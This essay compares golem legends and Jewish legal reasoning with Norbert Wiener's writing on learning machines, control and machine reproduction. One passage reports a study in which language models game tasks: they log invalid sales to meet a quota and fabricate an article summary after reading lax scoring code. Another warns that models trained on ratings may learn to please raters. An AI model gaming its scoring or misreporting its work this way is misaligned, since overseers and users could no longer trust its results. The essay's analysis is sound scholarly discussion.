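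Nevins, who cites Sherwin as a reason to take golem texts seriously, supplies much of the legal reasoning that Sherwin left out. In the Talmud, a person who sends an agent to do something forbidden is generally not liable, because the agent should have refused. One opinion limits this rule to agents who are free to refuse. A smart appliance is not free to refuse and cannot pay a fine, so it looks like its user's tool. But it also determines how to carry out a request, as a driverless car chooses its route, and this makes the user a less direct cause of the result. Nevins concludes that the user is partly responsible when such a machine does work on the Sabbath.

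Partial responsibility is tolerable in questions of Sabbath observance, but much less so when somebody gets hurt. Nevins quotes Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, who feared that a clever thief could commit a perfect crime through a chain of devices so indirect that the old rules of damage would not apply to him. Lichtenstein wanted rabbis to close this gap, and Nevins closes part of it by ruling that humans must authorize any lethal action, because otherwise commanders could release weapons without having to answer for the results. In the lecture he also borrows the law of the goring ox, under which an owner's liability depends on whether the animal has done harm before. By that standard, a company that kept running a system after it had misbehaved would owe more than one caught by surprise.

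Rosen's *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* describes an Israeli case about DABUS, a machine whose developer sought patents in its name. Michael Vigoda of the Ministry of Justice compared AI in Jewish law to fruit, pigeons, honey, fish and servants, among other things, and concluded that whatever an AI invents belongs to its creator. The patent office refused the application. If the maker owns what the machine produces, he should arguably also be responsible for the damage it causes.

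### What a maker owes the golem

Sherwin's 2007 article describes no duty toward a golem and lets people destroy one that has outlived its purpose. Neither Rubin nor The Forward reports such a duty in *Golems Among Us*. Sherwin compares embryos to golems, and in a passage Rubin quotes, he requires that embryos have "a viable purpose", preferably the health of existing people. Ashkenazi likewise thought that Zeira should not have destroyed a useful creature. Both limits exist for the sake of the people who benefit.

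The older texts offered grounds for stronger duties toward a golem. Jewish law makes people responsible for the welfare of animals, so Emden's beast in human form might have had some claim against cruelty if it could suffer, but Emden discussed only whether one may kill it. Ashkenazi's comparison of the golem to an orphan goes further, because someone who counts as a parent presumably has a parent's obligations, but he used it only to ask whether the golem belonged to Israel. Sherwin also compared machines to children, but only to say that machines need not resemble us.

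Christian writers sometimes showed more concern for artificial creatures. *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents* (LaGrandeur, 2014) compares the golem with the homunculus, an artificial man that some medieval and Renaissance authors hoped to grow from human semen. One early recipe recommended cutting the creature open alive and rubbing its fluids on one's feet in order to walk on water. The medieval theologian William of Auvergne objected that it is wrong to make artificial animals just to kill them for other purposes. His objection would also condemn the making of the Sabbath calf, on which Sherwin's case for useful golems depends.

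LaGrandeur argues more broadly that people define "human" to exclude whomever they want to use. In 1291 the kabbalist Bahya ben Asher explained that Rava could give the man he made a soul capable of movement, but not the rational soul from which speech comes. LaGrandeur sees the same standard in Aristotle's defense of slavery and in the sixteenth-century writers who justified forcing American Indians into servitude by claiming that they could not reason.

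This is a good reason to distrust a convenient definition, though it doesn't show that any particular exclusion is mistaken. The defenders of slavery were wrong to claim that Indians couldn't reason, but whether a machine has anything to lose is a separate question. The charge of self-interest also doesn't apply well to Ashkenazi, who had no golem to put to work. It applies much better to a company that sells the labor of machines, which would have good reason to like Sherwin's suggestion that machines should remain machines.

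Nevins shows how the definition can change. He grants that machines may compute and even generate speech, but argues that they cannot feel responsible, fear failure or love. Some human beings cannot do these things either, but he argues that they still belong to the class of beings who can. This comes close to Ashkenazi's appeal to birth, which Nevins calls reductive. His argument depends on the claim that machines lack a sense of self, which may well be true, but he acknowledges that consciousness is poorly understood. None of his three formal rulings establishes a duty to machines.

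Michael Rosen, an attorney, has since written *Like Silicon from Clay*, which, according to Aish's *Judaism & AI* (2025), treats the golem and two kinds of spirit from Jewish legend as guides to AI. In his earlier essay, Rosen calls the golem's existence "conditional and revocable" and argues that humans keep the moral authority to destroy it because they made it. But making something cannot be enough to give someone that authority, or parents would have it over their children. Rosen would also have to claim that a golem has no inner life, and the Civitas Institute's reviewer complains that his book is unclear about whether robots could have one or would only simulate it.

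The Jewish Link (2025) comes closest to proposing a duty toward machines. The article accepts that a golem has no soul, but suggests that a reasoning being, whether golem or AI, might fall under the basic laws that apply to everyone, such as the bans on murder and theft. People would then have to avoid harming it in return, because society would otherwise become chaotic. This protects the machine more than Sherwin does, though for the sake of public order rather than the machine's welfare.

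If Leiner was right, much of this would have to change, but perhaps not at once. In a passage quoted by The Forward, Sherwin wrote that each embryo "and perhaps each golem" has a potential for personhood that most never realize. He did not think that potential alone deserved protection. On that reasoning, a maker could still destroy a golem until it became human, after which destroying it would be murder. The maker would therefore need a way to tell when the change had happened, but would have a strong motive not to check. Shutting the golem down every Friday, a harmless precaution with a beast, would at least need its consent or a very good reason once it was human.

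Responsibility for its actions would shift as well. Under the Talmudic rule that Nevins uses, an agent who could have refused bears the blame, so a maker might escape liability for a golem's acts just when he acquired duties toward it. In a case from the same passage, a master tells his slave to steal. The slave is responsible for the theft, but he has no property and does not have to pay the fine until he is free. A machine that became a person while a company still owned it would be in much the same position.

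## Norbert Wiener's learning machine beside Sherwin's golem

Sherwin tells makers to keep control of what they make, but says little about how a machine would escape that control. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), whom Sherwin cites on golems and machines, had worked out an explanation forty years earlier. He was a mathematician at MIT and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener discusses three subjects that he thinks bear on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce, and people and machines working together.

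### A program that beat its maker

Wiener's main example of a learning machine is a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. After a day or so of practice, it beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. Samuel was no expert, and with some instruction he began to win again. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program left the false impression that checkers was a "solved" game, and researchers largely ignored checkers for the next 25 years. Wiener's argument relies only on the period when Samuel lost. He reasons that Samuel would have had no difficulty defeating the program if he had foreseen all of its new habits.

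Wiener defines a learning machine as one that adjusts how it acts to score better on a set criterion, which in checkers is winning. In his simplified account, the machine rates each legal move on several features, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. Three of the features are command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces, and Wiener gives 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible sets of weights for them. The ratings of the two moves below are invented for illustration.

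| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Total with 9:4:4 | Total with 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18 + 4 + 4 = 26 | 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 + 8 + 12 = 29 | 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 |

With the first set of weights, the machine plays B, which does well on pieces. After a run of games, it reviews its record and adjusts the weights to favor whatever appeared mainly in the games it won. If that was command of the board, the weights might shift to 10:3:2, and the machine would play A. An opponent's learned trick of baiting it with pieces would then no longer work.

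Nobody instructed the machine to favor A, and its programmer may not have expected it to. But its criterion is still winning, so it gets better at winning whether or not its owner should want that.

Samuel disliked the conclusions that Wiener drew from such programs. In a 1960 essay in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations. Samuel answered in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage reprinted on the website Today in Science History. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own or followed from them.

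Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's warning doesn't depend on a machine having one. A machine that pursues only what its programmers specified will ignore anything they forgot to specify.

### Getting what you asked for

Wiener illustrates this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A soldier back from India shows an English couple a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that their son has died in an accident and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish him back, hear knocking at the door, and use the last wish to send the ghost away.

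Wiener writes that magic of this kind grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expects the same of machines that learn. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if it means exterminating its own side, unless the programmers have included survival in the definition of victory. Wiener thought the United States and Russia might already be considering such machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The programmers would also have had to guess at the rules, because nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic bombs.

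Language models now do something similar on a smaller scale. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested leading models of 2025 in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter. It has too few valid sales to meet its quota, but it can meet it by logging an invalid one, such as a sale that belongs to someone else. Every leading model gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, made gaming more common. In four pairs of models, the rate was 32 to 170 percent higher after this training.

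These results don't match the story exactly. In another setting, a model found that the file for one of its tasks was empty. It read the scoring code, which checked little more than the format of the answer, and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. The couple in the story get into trouble because of how a wish was worded, but the model's behavior seems to come less from wording than from a habit of aiming at the score. The researchers could not tell how much of this it had learned from exploits that succeeded in training.

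Wiener argues that people usually escape the couple's fate because they compare their progress with their expectations as they go. A person receives the feedback and can still turn back. Catastrophe becomes much more likely if the feedback runs entirely inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He says he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree.

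In the 1960 essay, Wiener had already seen that having a means of control might not be enough. *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017) quotes two of his reasons. A driver may react only after the car has hit the wall, and the people in charge of a machine may lack the information they need to know that they should intervene. The second reason also counts against Sherwin's signals for when to stop.

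Wiener has a similar doubt about fail-safe devices. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding if it breaks down, because the engineer knows which failure to guard against. Wiener thinks such devices have very little value against a danger that nobody has recognized. The letter on the golem's forehead has the same weakness, since it helps only if the maker realizes when to erase it.

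Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. When they told the models not to use a particular exploit, invalid sales fell almost to zero, but cheating on the coding problems fell much less. They add that in real use nobody would know every exploit to forbid. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested newer models in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* and found that most cheated less often after a vague warning, and less still when the instructions identified the shortcut.

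### Gadget worshipers

Wiener also asked why anyone would hand important decisions to such machines. He blamed "gadget worshipers", his term for engineers and managers, capitalist or communist, who are impatient with human unreliability. He thought they liked subordinates who never talk back and were delighted to find that machines could fill that role.

They also want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to chance, to their superiors, or to a device they don't fully understand but presume to be objective. Wiener admits that this less obvious motive is hard to establish in any particular case. He compares them to castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and to the organizers of a firing squad who load some of the rifles with blanks. He expects the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

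Wiener offers analogies here but no real evidence about engineers. If he is even partly right, though, Sherwin's proposal to make owners and managers liable seems more useful against gadget worshipers than his advice about wisdom, because liability works whatever their motives are.

Wiener's own remedy was to leave people the work they do better, which in his day included handling vague ideas, and to give machines the rest. He doubted, for example, that anyone could write down complete rules for what makes a translation good, so he proposed that an expert translator correct the machine's exercises, as a schoolteacher does, until perhaps it needed only an occasional refresher course. Companies now use a similar method when they train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. But people can correct only the errors they notice, and a machine that learns from their ratings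 may learn to please them instead of getting things right.

Sherwin would have liked some of Wiener's joint systems less than others. Wiener belonged to a group working on artificial limbs, and he describes a motorized hand controlled by electrical signals from the muscles in the stump. Pressure gauges in the fingers could send vibrations to the skin to restore a kind of touch. Sherwin had no reason to object to this kind of healing. But Wiener goes on to limbs and organs that people never had, and counts a ship's propeller as an artificial pair of dolphin's flukes. He does not draw the line between repair and enhancement that Sherwin needed.

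### Machines that reproduce

Golems cannot reproduce, and Sherwin takes this partly as a safeguard against their multiplying out of control. Wiener set out to prove that machines can. He treats a machine as a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, so that a copy has to behave like the original but need not look like it. He leaves most of the mathematics to another book, but the method goes roughly as follows:

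1. Take a machine whose inner workings are unknown, and a blank machine built from a set of standard components. The right mixture of these components can imitate any machine of the relevant kind as closely as one likes.
2. Feed the same random electrical noise to the unknown machine and to each component.
3. Multiply the unknown machine's output by the output of one component, and average the product over time. This average is the amount of that component in the mixture.
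4. Do the same for every component, and set the dials of the blank machine to the averages. It now behaves like the original.

In symbols, if *y* is the output of the unknown machine and *u*ₖ is the output of component *k*, the amount of that component is

*c*ₖ = average of (*y* × *u*ₖ).

The method works because Wiener chooses components so that the average product of two components' outputs is zero if the components are different and one if they are the same. Multiplying and averaging therefore picks out one component's share and cancels the others.

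The averages can set the dials directly, so no person has to take the readings. A copy can serve as the original for the next copy, which inherits any errors. Wiener concludes that machines could have heredity and variation, and so a kind of evolution by natural selection.

Wiener's machine reproduces only in a limited sense, since somebody must first supply the blank machine. Wiener called his method an existence proof and said that living things certainly don't reproduce this way. He was arguing against the assumption that only God and living beings can make others in their own image. His chapter on reproduction does not discuss machines multiplying out of control.

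Wiener's argument still weakens Sherwin's safeguard. It removes any reason to think that machines are sterile by nature, as golems are. It also raises a problem Sherwin didn't consider. If copies vary, a maker who has carefully inspected the first machine knows less about its descendants.

### How much golem there is in Wiener

Wiener called the question of how people and machines should relate to each other one of the great problems of the future. He also called the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem", as Sherwin says in his 2007 article. Sherwin also credits him with the idea that the legend anticipated this problem, but Wiener did not write that.

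Wiener mentions the golem only twice in the text. First, he says that two hundred years earlier the Inquisition would have condemned anyone who claimed to make machines that learn or reproduce, unless the inventor could win over a great patron, as Rabbi Loew won over the Emperor Rudolf. On the last page, he uses the golem to explain the title: he has discussed creative activity "from God to the machine" under one set of concepts, and the golem stands for the machine.

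Wiener's warnings about control come from stories other than the golem legend. Besides the monkey's paw, he uses Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and forgets the spell that stops it, and a fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a murderous jinni and has to trick it back into its jar. Rubin, in The New Atlantis, had already noticed that the golem has a "minuscule part" in the book. Wiener writes that legends and myths in general warn of the dangers of sorcery, and Sherwin seems to have attributed this general point to the golem legend specifically.

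Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, also counts two mentions but thinks Wiener's title is deliberate. For Ambrus, the golem sums up Wiener's thinking because it obeys blindly but can escape control. This describes Wiener's machines well, but the connection is largely Ambrus's own, since Wiener never writes about a golem escaping control.

Wiener could have found the example he needed in the golem legend. Peretz's golem, which did its job too thoroughly, illustrates much the same point as the monkey's paw. Rubin also describes Rosenberg's golem as reasonable "in a literal-minded way". More recently, the Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* uses a golem without common sense to explain the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sherwin doesn't draw this lesson in his 2007 article, although it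 would have given him a much better reason to cite Wiener.

### Scholem's computer

Sherwin's other authority is Gershom Scholem, who made the comparison in more detail. Sherwin says that Scholem named the first computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute "Golem One" in 1965. It was actually the successor to WEIZAC, which made its first calculations in 1955, according to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*. Scholem suggested the name Golem Aleph (aleph is the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet) to Chaim Pekeris, who had led the WEIZAC project. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name.

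On June 17, 1965, Scholem compared the golem of Prague to a new golem, the computer, though not altogether seriously. He said the old golem came to life through combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters, while the new one needed only zero and one, a simplification that would have pleased the old kabbalists. The power of God's name moved the old golem, and electricity moved the new one. The old golem also grew, whereas computers would probably shrink. Scholem ended by asking the new golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

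Scholem also mentioned a difference more important than any of these likenesses. He doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, but the computer seemed able, in some ways, to learn and improve itself. Scholem congratulated the modern kabbalists on this. It worried Wiener. The runaway golem of Chelm only gets bigger, whereas a machine that learns will get better at pursuing whatever goal it has, including one that its makers have described badly.

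### Permission and control

Sherwin and Wiener both accept that people may build such machines, and both judge a technique by its purpose. Wiener considers the study of automata a legitimate form of curiosity. For him, the sin is to use great powers for base purposes, such as personal profit or nuclear war. He calls this misuse of automation "sorcery", which resembles the accusation that Sherwin wanted to clear golem makers of. Sherwin also has a religious reason to build, because he reads Genesis as saying that the world was "created to be made", while Wiener relies only on curiosity and usefulness.

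Sherwin and Wiener disagree more about the maker's control over the creature. Sherwin says that the golem of the second stage always remains under its maker's control. Wiener asks whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, and turns to the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil, whom God made, competes with God for human souls. If God is all-powerful, the contest is pointless. Wiener therefore imagines a limited creator who might lose, as Arthur Samuel did to his checkers program. In Sherwin's account, makers usually lose control because they lacked wisdom or waited too long. Wiener thinks a careful maker could lose too, because a learning machine develops habits that nobody planned.

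Wiener says much less about what a machine is. He assumes that human purposes come first, and he compares brains with computers mainly by size and flexibility. He estimates that a computer with the powers of a brain would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper. He does not ask whether such a machine would have any standing of its own, so Wiener's book contains nothing like Sherwin's suggestion that machines might be a separate species.
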